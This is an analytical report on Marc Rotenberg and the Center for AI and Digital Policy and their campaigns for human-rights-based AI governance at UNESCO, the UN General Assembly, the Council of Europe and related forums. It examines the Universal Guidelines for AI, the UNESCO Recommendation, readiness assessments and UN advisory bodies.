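# Marc Rotenberg on UNESCO, the UN and global AI governance

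## Who Marc Rotenberg is and what he wants from international rules

Marc Rotenberg is an American lawyer who founded and directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit research and advocacy organisation in Washington, D.C. CAIDP presses governments and international bodies to govern artificial intelligence through human rights law. It has taken its requests to UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education, science and culture), the UN General Assembly and related bodies, and the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. These forums can agree on standards and set up bodies to study and report, but they cannot pass a law that binds a country against its will. Rotenberg has spent much of his career persuading governments to adopt such standards and then reminding them of those commitments.

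Rotenberg worked on privacy before he turned to AI. From 1994 to 2020 he led the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and advocacy group, according to InfluenceWatch's profile *Center for AI and Digital Policy*. During those years he also sat on expert panels on cryptography and computer security for the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, and on cyberspace law for UNESCO, according to the Federalist Society's *Marc Rotenberg*.

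Shortly after EPIC began, its staff set up the Public Voice, a project to bring civil society groups into international decisions about the internet. Rotenberg (2018) described one of its first campaigns in *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation*, a speech to an OECD strategy group. When justice ministries and intelligence agencies wanted to limit encryption, the Public Voice brought cryptographers and legal scholars to meet the OECD's members. The OECD later adopted guidelines that acknowledged police concerns but left room for innovation. At a ministerial meeting in Seoul in 2008, civil society groups asked for the formal standing that trade unions and business already had at the OECD, and they got an advisory council. Rotenberg's own account does not establish how much the experts changed the cryptography guidelines, but it does show the origins of the method CAIDP still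 uses, which is to find the body where governments are drafting a standard, bring experts to it and ask for a lasting place for the public.

Rotenberg served on the OECD's AI Group of Experts and helped draft the OECD AI Principles of 2019, according to the American Law Institute's *Marc Rotenberg*. The G20 countries endorsed the principles the same year.

The Michael Dukakis Institute (2020), a Boston policy institute led by the former governor of Massachusetts, announced on 1 July 2020 that Rotenberg would join it to launch a centre on AI and digital policy. The centre, CAIDP, was to assess countries' practices and promote an alliance of democracies on digital governance. It later became an independent organisation in Washington. In December 2020 CAIDP released its first survey of national AI policies, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, which covered 30 countries. The survey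 is now the yearly CAIDP Index, which rates countries' policies and practices. The 2026 edition has three volumes.

Much of the rest of CAIDP's work is writing statements, some in response to governments' calls for comment and others unprompted. In March 2025 it sent seven. One went to the government of Lesotho, which was drafting a national AI policy, and another to a global commission on military AI. The other five went to committees and agencies in Washington, where CAIDP also files complaints with regulators. CAIDP also trains people. Its website lists a policy clinic, a fellowship, and one research group for 2021, two for 2022 and three each for 2023 and 2024. According to the OECD's *Marc Rotenberg*, the resulting network reaches more than 80 countries.

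### The Universal Guidelines for AI

CAIDP asks governments to adopt the Universal Guidelines for AI more often than any other document. The guidelines, which predate CAIDP, appeared in Brussels on 23 October 2018, during the annual international conference of data protection commissioners. They set out twelve principles in about a page.

Rotenberg helped draft the Guidelines while he was president of EPIC, and CAIDP later took them over as its programme. The evidence from 2018 points to the Public Voice, and EPIC behind it, as their source. In mid-October of that year, EPIC (2018) reported that Rotenberg had asked several groups for input on a one-page document of principles. Three days after the launch, EPIC (2018) cited the Public Voice as the author in a filing to the US National Science Foundation. Homo Digitalis (2018), a Greek digital rights group that signed the Guidelines, wrote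 that EPIC had published them. CAIDP's *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023), a page for the fifth anniversary, attributes them to computer scientists, human rights experts, advocates and scientific societies, and lists EPIC but not CAIDP among the organisations that endorsed them in 2018. The dates rule out CAIDP as the author, though some later texts credit it, including Shobhanee's (2025) post on a professional forum, *Universal Guideline for AI by CAIDP*.

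The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) open with two rights for individuals. The first is to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them, including the factors, logic and techniques that produced it. The second is to have a person make the final determination. The Public Voice qualified both rights in an explanatory memorandum. It conceded that an individual may be unable to interpret the basis of a particular decision, and asked only that an explanation be possible. It also conceded that nobody can insert a human decision before each action of a self-driving car, so in such cases the right is only to a human assessment after the system has failed.

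Seven obligations follow, and they fall on the "institutions", public or private, that develop and deploy AI:

- **Identification:** the public must be able to learn which institution is responsible for a system.
- **Fairness:** systems must not reflect unfair bias or make impermissibly discriminatory decisions.
- **Assessment and accountability:** an institution may deploy a system only after an adequate evaluation of its purpose, benefits and risks, and it answers for the system's decisions.
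- **Accuracy, reliability and validity:** institutions must ensure all three in the decisions their systems make.
- **Data quality:** institutions must establish where their data came from and whether it suits the use.
- **Public safety:** institutions must assess the risks of systems that control physical devices, and install safety controls.
- **Cybersecurity:** institutions must secure their systems against attack.

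The third of these is the most demanding. The memorandum treats assessment as a way to decide whether a system should exist at all, rather than only to list and manage its risks, so a project with substantial risks "should not move forward".

The two prohibitions are absolute. No institution may establish or maintain a secret profiling system, because people cannot hold anyone to account for a profile they do not know about. No national government may keep a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents, which the Guidelines call "unitary scoring". Data protection law already disfavours universal identifiers, single numbers that let an agency link records about a person across different areas of life. A unitary score goes further because it also fixes in advance how a person will fare in many of those areas. The scoring ban covers only governments because The Public Voice reasoned that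 competition and regulation might restrain a private score, while nothing comparable would restrain a state's. Rotenberg told the OECD in November 2018 that the scoring ban was perhaps the most important of the twelve principles, and cited China's social credit system as the danger.

In an earlier draft on EPIC's website, which still has a blank where the signatories' names would go, the ban covered any score that a government might keep on its citizens. Read literally, that would have included a tax office's fraud score or a national examination mark. The final text bans only a "general-purpose" score, which spares those uses, but a government could easily defend its scores by saying that each has a specific purpose.

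The twelfth principle, the termination obligation, requires an institution that has established an AI system to shut it down "if human control of the system is no longer possible". This wording also changed from the draft, which would have required termination in advance, if the institution "will lose control". The final version applies only once control is gone, when the institution may no longer be able to comply. Neither version defines control or specifies who decides that it has ended. Still, the clause brought loss of control into a document otherwise about credit, jobs and criminal sentencing, and Rotenberg has remained concerned with the subject. In March 2023, according to InfluenceWatch, he signed the open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments.

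The 2018 prohibitions do not include facial recognition, mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, all of which CAIDP now wants banned or restricted. CAIDP lists sustainability and gender equity as issues that have emerged since then. According to the agenda in CAIDP's *Universal Guidelines for AI*, Niharika Gujela and Jens Meijen presented a paper at the 2023 anniversary conference proposing an obligation to cover environmental and informational risks, and Heramb Podar presented one describing existential risk as the Guidelines' "blind spot".

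In *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018), EPIC called the Guidelines "the first human rights framework for AI". Amnesty International, Access Now and others had issued the Toronto Declaration, on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning, five months earlier, and the Public Voice's own memorandum lists it as a reference. The Guidelines cover more issues than the Declaration, so EPIC's claim holds only in a narrower form. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of ethics guidelines from around the world, lists the Guidelines among texts from Sony, SAP, PwC and many others.

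More than 150 experts and 40 organisations had signed by the day of the launch, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the European consumer organisation BEUC. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Giovanni Buttarelli, added his support that day. These endorsements carry weight, but the totals are weaker evidence. The list of organisations on CAIDP's page includes "Nn3rBi4GwJMRk", supposedly of Fiji, which suggests that nobody screened the entries closely. When CAIDP reopened the list in 2023, at least 16 of the roughly 120 individuals who signed gave CAIDP as their affiliation.

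### What each kind of instrument can compel

The Guidelines are a civil society text and bind nobody. They will have force only if governments adopt them, and governments acting together can choose from several kinds of instrument.

A UNESCO recommendation is a standard that member states adopt and then apply at home in their own way. All 193 members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. UNESCO asks them to report regularly on their progress and offers help applying it, but a state that ignores the text faces no penalty.

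The UN General Assembly, too, can only recommend how governments should behave. Its resolutions have more effect inside the UN, where it can create new bodies and decide what they do. In August 2025 it used that power to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments on AI governance.

Summit declarations carry even less weight. They are political statements by the governments that choose to sign, and no permanent organisation checks what happens afterwards, so follow-up depends on the next host's interest.

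A treaty is different because a state that ratifies it takes on duties under international law. The treaty that matters most to CAIDP is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is the continent's human rights organisation, separate from the European Union and larger than it. Governments negotiated the text, with civil society, companies and academics as observers, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Parties commit to keeping activities throughout an AI system's life consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Convention also has chapters on legal remedies, managing risks and impacts, and oversight. Countries outside Europe may join. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind.

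The Convention does not bind anyone yet. Signing it signals an intention to join, but the full duties apply only after ratification and entry into force. It can enter into force no sooner than three months after it has five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By 15 June 2026, when Albania signed, it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch government's treaty record. The EU is not a Council of Europe member state, so its ratification does not count towards the required three.

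Even if the Convention enters into force, it will leave governments considerable choice in how they regulate companies. It covers public authorities directly. Each party must also address the risks from private firms acting on their own account, but may decide how, and the declarations in the Dutch record already differ. Norway will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private actors. The EU will rely on its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems by level of risk. Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". Since private companies build most of the systems, much of the treaty's effect in practice will depend on these choices.

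An advocate therefore has to weigh wide support against legal force. UNESCO's text has the support of 193 governments but is not binding, while the Convention would be binding but lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly argued in October 2020 that soft law and self-regulation had not proved sufficient to protect human rights from AI. Rotenberg is more hopeful about soft law. In his OECD speech he called the organisation's 1980 Privacy Guidelines, which are also not binding, the most enduring example of a framework that promotes economic development and protects rights. CAIDP campaigns for both binding and non-binding texts.

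### Rotenberg's position

Rotenberg gave that speech four weeks after the Brussels launch, and it contains most of what he has argued since. He said that civil society fully supported using AI against problems such as climate change and disease, but that governments should set guidelines "at the outset" to safeguard human rights and democratic values. For him, those values come from existing law. In later writing he has warned about promoters of a technology who instead claim that long-standing rights to dignity, autonomy and privacy must change to make room for it.

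Starting from existing law also has a practical advantage, because advocates can use procedures that already exist. In 2022 CAIDP urged the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to encourage states to report on how AI affects the rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Parties to that treaty must already report periodically on those rights, so the request required no new agreement. The weakness of this approach is that human rights treaties impose duties on states and affect a company only when a state acts.

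Rotenberg also wants some uses of AI banned outright. He called these limits "red lines" that "should not be crossed whatever the promised benefits". He wants them drawn early because governments will find it easy to adopt tools that score and evaluate people ("The logic of the technology will almost require it", he told the OECD), and the tools become harder to assess and control once they are in place. A regulator who prefers to weigh the risks and benefits of each use can reply that a ban works only if the banned use is well defined, and the redrafting of the scoring clause gives that reply some support. The two approaches can be combined, as in the EU's AI Act, which sorts most uses by risk and bans a few, including social scoring.

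Third, Rotenberg wants governments to carry out what they have already endorsed. He has pointed out that the UNESCO Recommendation opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, yet many countries that adopted it still use AI for those purposes. China is his main example, though he acknowledges a dispute over how far its social credit system extends. On this view, a way to check whether countries follow the existing principles is worth more than another declaration, and the public should be involved in the checking because a country's AI policy "should not be based simply on the views of government and industry".

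CAIDP made similar requests in its September 2025 statement to the General Assembly. It asked for a special rapporteur on AI and human rights (an independent expert who investigates and reports), a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and endorsement of the Council of Europe Convention. It also asked for red lines against AI systems that undermine human rights, and for any such systems already in use to be terminated. The UN Human Rights Council could create the rapporteur's post with a single vote. The weapons ban, which CAIDP wants in a binding treaty, would require governments to negotiate and ratify a text.

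## The UNESCO Recommendation and the campaign to carry it out

At UNESCO, CAIDP's main request is that governments carry out the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which they adopted in November 2021.

### Drafting and adoption

UNESCO's General Conference, the meeting of all its member states, commissioned the Recommendation in November 2019. The Director-General appointed a group of experts in March 2020, and the group, working online because of the pandemic, had a first version by early May. UNESCO ran a public consultation that summer. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) records more than 800 online responses, about 1,000 participants in regional meetings and workshops, and more than 50,000 comments in all. The experts revised their version, and UNESCO sent it to governments in September 2020.

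Governments then negotiated the wording at meetings in April and June 2021. Two changes from the experts' draft matter for CAIDP's campaign. The experts had recommended that member states "apply the provisions". UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), dated 25 June, loosens that commitment by adding "on a voluntary basis" after "apply". The final version is firmer on surveillance, because its paragraph on choosing an AI method includes a sentence about social scoring or mass surveillance that the experts' draft lacked. The drafts don't show whether governments accepted one change in exchange for the other.

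The negotiators also narrowed the Recommendation's scope. The 2020 draft listed "weaponization" among the ethical issues that AI raises. The later text covers only matters within UNESCO's mandate and refers to "dual use", meaning technology with both civilian and military applications. CAIDP therefore has to seek a ban on autonomous weapons elsewhere.

Many states insisted during the negotiations that the instrument was entirely voluntary, according to *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) by Global Partners Digital (GPD), a human rights group that had followed the talks and commented on earlier drafts. GPD still expected the text to carry weight. It was the first instrument specifically on AI that governments had negotiated at the global level, and GPD thought that people drafting rules in the European Union and the Council of Europe might draw on it.

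The drafts contain no direct evidence that the Universal Guidelines for AI influenced the Recommendation. The preamble of the 2020 draft named several earlier statements of principle, including the Toronto and Montreal Declarations but not the Guidelines, and governments later deleted the list.

### The structure, and the sentence on surveillance

The adopted text, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has 141 numbered paragraphs. It begins with four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. It then gives ten principles that make those values more concrete, and sets out what governments should do about them in eleven policy areas. A chapter on monitoring follows.

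Privacy shows how the layers connect. Human dignity is one of the values, and the principles include a right to privacy throughout the life of an AI system, as a condition of dignity. Under data policy, UNESCO asks states to adopt or enforce privacy laws and to ensure that people can see and erase their personal data in AI systems, with some exceptions. In the monitoring chapter, it asks states to evaluate "credibly and transparently" whether their policies work, according to their own conditions and constitutional arrangements, so each government designs its own evaluation.

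Rotenberg's complaint that governments ignore what they have endorsed relies on one sentence in the principle on proportionality: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Earlier sentences in the same paragraph set conditions for using AI. The method should suit a legitimate aim, respect human rights and rest on sound science, and a person should make the final decision where the effects may be irreversible or a matter of life and death. The sentence on scoring and surveillance has no such conditions. Because the Recommendation offers guidance to companies as well as states, the sentence is also broader than the scoring ban in the Universal Guidelines, which covers only governments.

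CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*, an extract from the 2026 Index, says that the Recommendation "explicitly bans" both uses. This description is common, and Digital Watch's news report on the adoption, *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI*, also refers to explicit bans. It is right in one respect, since the sentence names both practices and allows no exceptions. But the sentence only advises against them. The drafters used "should not" for scoring and surveillance, although earlier in the same paragraph they wrote that the use of an AI method "must not violate or abuse human rights". Member states also apply the Recommendation voluntarily. GPD's wording, that the Recommendation "calls for" prohibition, is more accurate.

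The Recommendation also leaves both terms undefined. A government that scans faces in every railway station, for example, can call this targeted policing. GPD raised a similar concern about other terms in the text, such as "ethical values" and "just" societies, fearing that states would interpret them to suit themselves.

Governments that practise mass surveillance also endorsed the sentence, which a sceptic can take as proof that it required nothing of them. The best reply is that a government cannot easily dismiss a standard it has accepted as foreign, and this helps critics at home and abroad. But a legislature or regulator has to put the sentence into domestic law to stop a particular system, as CAIDP has urged Britain to do.

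Paragraph 57 is less famous but may be more useful to advocates. In it, UNESCO asks public authorities to assess the AI systems they already have and those they plan, and to prohibit any whose use would violate the state's human rights obligations. This request is also voluntary, but the obligations are binding because they come from treaties the state has ratified. The paragraph fits Rotenberg's preference for existing law, and it can cover uses of AI that nobody thought to name in 2021.

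### How a readiness assessment works

Many governments lacked the laws, staff or infrastructure to act on the Recommendation. UNESCO therefore committed to developing a readiness assessment for countries and an ethical impact assessment for individual AI systems.

UNESCO staff wrote the first of these in 2022 with guidance from an international expert group. They started with desk research to break the Recommendation's broad subjects into concrete indicators, according to UNESCO's online summary, *Readiness assessment methodology*. UNESCO published the result as *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023).

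An assessment begins only if a government wants one. UNESCO and the country then agree which organisations will take part and divide the work between them. In Chile, the first country to finish, UNESCO hired a local consulting firm, which worked directly with a government ministry and completed the four phases in under a year.

The assessors look at five dimensions. The legal dimension covers a country's laws, policies and institutions, including its data protection rules. The social and cultural dimension includes inclusion and public trust. The scientific and educational dimension covers research and teaching, and the economic dimension covers jobs and investment. The technical and infrastructural dimension includes internet connections and computing capacity. ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*, a report on the tool's publication, describes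 the tool as a test of whether existing laws are adequate and whether public servants have the necessary technical skills.

The work leads to a country report with findings and recommendations, and Cambodia's is typical. The country's contact point added a summary of the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) to an OECD database of AI policies. The summary credits the government with joining regional talks on AI governance and notes work on personal data protection, cybersecurity and AI ethics guidelines. But Cambodia had no finalised national AI strategy, and its institutions were somewhat fragmented.

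Those findings suggest that the Cambodian government should finish the strategy, complete the data protection law and settle which institution is responsible for what. It has no duty to do any of this, and the Recommendation sets no deadline. Doing it all would show only that the government was better prepared. A readiness assessment covers laws and capacities, so it is a poor way to find out whether a police force already uses AI for mass surveillance. The self-assessment in paragraph 57 would be the place to examine that, and it is up to the authorities to carry it out.

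The available figures measure different stages of this process. In 2023 UNESCO planned to support more than 50 countries. By early 2026 it had supported more than 40, or about a fifth of its members, according to CAIDP. Fewer have completed an assessment. *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* (Yoder and Randolph, 2025) lists 15 countries that had done so by May 2025: six in Latin America and the Caribbean, five in sub-Saharan Africa, and Indonesia, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the Netherlands. Reports published since then include Bangladesh's, in November 2025 (UNDP, *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*, 2025), and India's, released at the AI summit in New Delhi (CADE, *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

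### Can assessments change what governments do?

The most obvious objection is that nobody enforces the results. UNESCO has argued that its monitoring chapter and two assessment tools set the Recommendation apart from other international instruments and will "ensure real change on the ground". That comparison is too generous. Parties to the main human rights treaties have to report to committees of independent experts, and the Recommendation provides for no such committee. In the monitoring chapter, UNESCO tells states only that they "may wish to consider" mechanisms such as an ethics commission or an observatory. A more modest and stronger defence is that many governments have only begun to write AI policy, and a specific list of gaps may be more useful to them than a reprimand. Rotenberg's slides for a talk in Toronto, *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (2026), link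 a Peruvian AI law to the readiness methodology, but the entry is too short to show whether the assessment led to the law.

A government also helps to write its own report. El Salvador's AI agency worked with UNESCO on the country's assessment. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*, the country has strong legal structures and is a regional leader on readiness indicators. That judgment may be correct, but the agency had an interest in a favourable one. UNESCO can answer that assessors need a government's cooperation to get information from ministries, and that no state would volunteer for a hostile audit. Using outside consultants, as in Chile, makes an assessment somewhat more independent, and journalists and local groups can challenge a published report. These safeguards work best in countries where people can criticise the government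 freely.

Other critics would prefer laws to assessments. UNESCO has said it chose its tools because it is impossible to regulate every aspect of AI without stifling innovation. This is a reason to use assessments alongside laws, and the Recommendation asks states for both. UNESCO wants governments to adopt "a regulatory framework" for ethical impact assessments, particularly those by public authorities.

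Such an assessment follows one AI system from its design to its use. Assessors identify the system's likely effects on human rights, labour rights and the environment, and plan how to prevent or reduce harm. If they find a potential risk to human rights, the developers should test the system broadly before releasing it, in real-world conditions if necessary. The process should include an external review, and the assessment should be public "where appropriate".

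GPD welcomed UNESCO's promise to ground the method in international human rights law, but warned that it might draw attention away from assessments concerned only with human rights. An ethical assessment weighs many kinds of benefit and harm, so an assessor could let a large benefit offset a violation of someone's rights. The Recommendation addresses this risk by making states' human rights obligations part of the assessment and requiring any limit on a right to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. CAIDP seems to share some of GPD's concern. In a 2025 statement to UN member states, it asked them both to make "human-rights-based impact assessments" mandatory and to implement the Recommendation.

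### CAIDP as advocate, examiner and partner

CAIDP lists monitoring the Recommendation among its goals, and has pressed governments to implement it since soon after its adoption. The edition of its Index that covered 2022, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2023), said that "Countries must begin implementation of the UNESCO AI Recommendation". CAIDP repeated the request in its 2023 plan for the UN's advisory body on AI. More recently, it has put more emphasis on binding law. The policy recommendations it issued with *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) named the Council of Europe's Convention and the EU's AI Act, but not the UNESCO text.

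CAIDP checks on governments mainly through the Index. The edition covering 2021 acknowledged the Recommendation's significance, and the next one made implementation a rating criterion. A year later, CAIDP refined the criterion to distinguish more finely between countries. In Rotenberg's 2026 slides, the criterion is the eleventh of twelve metrics, labeled "Implementing UNESCO Rec."

An outside examiner can correct some of the weaknesses of UNESCO's assessments. CAIDP's researchers work from public sources and do not need a government's permission, and the 2026 Index covers 90 countries, more than twice as many as UNESCO had supported. But it is hard to decide what counts as implementation. Yoder, who edits the Index, and Randolph, CAIDP's associate director, wrote that countries in Latin America, the Middle East, Asia and Africa had progressed most notably in implementing the Recommendation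 "by completing" the readiness assessment. By that standard, Saudi Arabia has made notable progress. Yet the assessment identifies what a country still has to do, and completing it does not show that the country has done any of it or has stopped scoring or surveillance.

A country's overall tier also says little about how far it has carried out the Recommendation. Rotenberg's slides put six countries in the top tier for 2026: Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Of these, only the Netherlands was among the 15 countries that had completed an assessment by May 2025. India, which launched its assessment in 2026, is in the fourth of five tiers. This makes sense because the other eleven metrics cover subjects such as human rights, public participation and algorithmic transparency, and a wealthy democracy can do well on those without UNESCO's help. A country's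 result on the UNESCO criterion alone would be a better guide than its tier.

CAIDP has also tried to influence UNESCO's advice to lawmakers. In August 2024 UNESCO asked for comments on a paper that described nine approaches to regulating AI. ANSI's *Feedback Sought* (2024), a notice from the American standards body, defined these approaches as "strategies, methods, and tools". CAIDP replied that UNESCO should combine those of the nine that overlapped and separate strategies from methods and tools. It wanted all regulation to be based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also asked UNESCO to cover more of the world and to track the progress of regulation. As a reason to regulate, it cited the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm.

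CAIDP also helps UNESCO directly. It assisted with a UNESCO project to train the national authorities that supervise AI systems. CAIDP says the project held sessions for more than 700 civil servants in 12 EU countries in 2025, or about 60 per country, and produced a toolkit for supervisors. Training that many officials could make a real difference to a small regulator, though attendance figures cannot show whether anyone supervises AI better as a result. Because EU countries also have to enforce the AI Act, their officials can use such training to apply binding law. CAIDP has also assisted with a UNESCO course on AI for civil servants, which the European Commission and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation support. The foundation, a private funder, also supported India's readiness assessment.

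CAIDP thus advocates UNESCO's programme, helps deliver it and assesses the governments that take part. Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for the social and human sciences, endorsed the Index and said that UNESCO was "proud to partner with CAIDP". In April 2026 she appeared at CAIDP's launch of the new Index as honorary chair of ShadowC20, an initiative that she and Rotenberg were to launch that day, according to CAIDP's *Ai and Democratic Values Roundtable* (2026).

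None of this is improper, and a small organisation gains access and expertise by working with the body it wants to influence. But the relationship gives CAIDP a reason to present the programme as a success, so its statements about progress, like Ramos's praise of the Index, are best read as those of a participant. CAIDP's comments on the regulation paper show that it is willing to criticise UNESCO's work. A tougher test of that willingness would be to publish, country by country, where governments that have completed an assessment still use AI for purposes the Recommendation rejects.

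### The position of the United States

The United States took no part in the 2021 adoption because it was not then a member of UNESCO. It had left at the end of 2018 and rejoined in July 2023. In July 2025 the State Department announced that the country would leave again on 31 December 2026. As of early December 2026, it is still a member.

Rotenberg sees the wider American retreat from international bodies as a danger to AI governance. In his slides, he cites the US withdrawal from 66 organisations and lists the country in the third tier of the 2026 Index, after a downgrade. Whitford (2026) suggested in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* that state laws may have kept the country from falling further.

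The Recommendation placed no legal duties on the United States, so leaving UNESCO will not release the country from any. The United States will lose its vote in the General Conference, which would have to approve any revision of the text, and its claim to the help that UNESCO offers member states. American companies will still sell AI systems in countries that have endorsed the Recommendation, and those governments can hold the companies to its standards if they first write them into their own laws.

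## The UN Advisory Body, the General Assembly and a special rapporteur for AI

At UNESCO, CAIDP has a finished text to defend. The UN's main political and human rights bodies had no comparable standard on AI when CAIDP wrote to them in 2022, so it has mostly asked them for new things: a panel of experts, a set of prohibitions, a weapons treaty and a post for a human rights investigator. Governments have so far created the panel.

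### The five-point plan and the Advisory Body

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council in July 2023 that he was convening a board to report on options for governing AI. The UN then invited outsiders to send papers by 30 September. A planning committee would read the papers and use them as background for the board, according to the UN's web page for the call, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. CAIDP sent a five-point plan urging the board to review national AI policies and practices, support the Universal Guidelines for AI, establish clear prohibitions on certain systems, create an International Panel on AI to monitor the technology's effects on society, and continue implementing the UNESCO Recommendation.

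Three of the five points extended work CAIDP was already doing. It reviews national policies every year in the CAIDP Index, and it was campaigning for both texts. The prohibitions and the panel were more ambitious because governments would have to act together.

The Advisory Body started in October 2023 with 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity, according to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its interim report that December proposed seven functions for international governance, including scanning for emerging risks and helping countries collaborate on data, computing capacity and talent (UN, 2023). In its reply of 31 March 2024, CAIDP proposed a ban on AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law, policies based on the UNESCO Recommendation and the Universal Guidelines,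 and a special rapporteur on AI and human rights. It also wanted the UN to help poorer countries build their own capacity.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. CEPA, a Washington think tank that disliked the report's seven recommendations, listed them as a scientific panel to report each year on risks and gaps in governance, a policy dialogue twice a year, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building capacity, a global fund, a data framework and an AI office in New York.

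Only the panel closely matches a point in CAIDP's plan. The policy dialogue would let governments share good practice, a much milder measure than reviewing each government's practices. The seven recommendations include no prohibition, no endorsement of the Guidelines and no special rapporteur. The network and the fund do meet CAIDP's later request for help to poorer countries, though many governments also wanted this help.

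CAIDP claims some credit for the panel. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the five-point plan "informed the report's recommendations". It may have, since the UN had promised to read the papers, but the only evidence Hickok and colleagues offer is the plan itself. The idea of a panel was much older. Canada and France announced an "International Panel on Artificial Intelligence" in December 2018 and later turned it into the Global Partnership on AI. In his July 2023 speech, Guterres welcomed calls from "some Member States" for a new UN entity on AI and named the UN's climate science panel as one possible model. The Advisory Body would very probably have considered a panel even if CAIDP had never written.

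Other groups also sought the Body's attention. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, answered the same call for papers with a ten-point plan in its *Submission to the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Distinguishing CAIDP's contribution from the others' would require a citation in the Body's papers or the word of someone who took part in the drafting. CAIDP's accounts of its own history are not a good substitute, since its *Recommendations for the United Nations Human Rights Council* (2025) credits the organisation with launching the Universal Guidelines in 2018, about two years before CAIDP existed.

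The report's critics thought it already gave the UN too much to do. Kerry (2024) argued in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly*, a commentary on a leaked draft, that governments were already cooperating on AI through flexible networks, and that the UN should concentrate on access to the technology and building capacity. CEPA complained that the core proposals had appeared in the draft of another UN agreement, the Global Digital Compact, while the Body was still debating them. If CEPA was right, diplomats and UN officials were working on the panel at the same time as the Body, which makes it even harder to trace the idea to any one submission.

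### The General Assembly's resolutions

In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted a US-led draft without a vote as its first resolution devoted to AI. Most of the text concerns safe AI and economic development. CAIDP cites it for one clause, in which the Assembly called on states and others to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law or that create "undue risks" for people's rights.

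The first test is very hard to fail, because a government can say that almost any system would be lawful with a warrant, a time limit or better data. The test of "undue risks" covers more, but the clause does not assign anyone to decide which risks are undue.

Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had gone further in September 2021, recommending that states expressly ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law and suspend the sale and use of high-risk systems until safeguards were in place. The Assembly's clause covers only use, not sale, and does not ask for legislation. In *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, ARTICLE 19 advised governments to read the resolution together with others that deal more closely with human rights, and to consult the existing special rapporteurs who had already studied AI.

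World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and in August 2025 the General Assembly passed resolution 79/325 to set up the panel and dialogue that the Compact had planned. PYMNTS's *UN Creates Two Mechanisms for Global Governance of AI* describes the Scientific Panel as an advisory body and the Global Dialogue as a forum for states and others. The panel's 40 members review existing research and summarise it in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They therefore cannot propose prohibitions, which CAIDP's plan had asked for along with a panel. For example, they could report that software for reading emotions has little scientific basis, but they could not recommend that governments ban it.

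In early 2025, CAIDP tried to tie the panel more closely to human rights by asking the UN to reserve a permanent seat for the special rapporteur it was proposing. There was no such rapporteur when the panel convened in February 2026, although its members include Sonia Livingstone, an expert on children's rights.

CAIDP has also warned that "Compute is not the sole indicator of risk to humanity". Some regulators decide which models need the closest attention by the amount of compute, or processing power, used to train them. That approach can identify the most capable systems, but it would have missed the Dutch benefits algorithm, which caused harm with very little computing power.

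### The 2025 Assembly and American opposition

On 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered in New York, CAIDP asked the Assembly for a special rapporteur, red lines, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and endorsement of the Council of Europe Convention. Rotenberg and Ayca Ariyoruk, a senior fellow at CAIDP, took part in AI events around the session. In the same weeks, officials and industry figures told the Security Council and the Assembly that AI needed more international scrutiny, according to Klare (2025) in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

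The United States took the opposite view. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, told the Security Council that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. Eighteen months earlier, under a different president, American diplomats had led the resolution that contains the "refrain from or cease" clause.

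No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so the United States could not stop the panel or the Dialogue. Its opposition matters more for red lines, because many of the companies that would have to respect them are American. Each government can sign the Council of Europe Convention without waiting for an Assembly vote.

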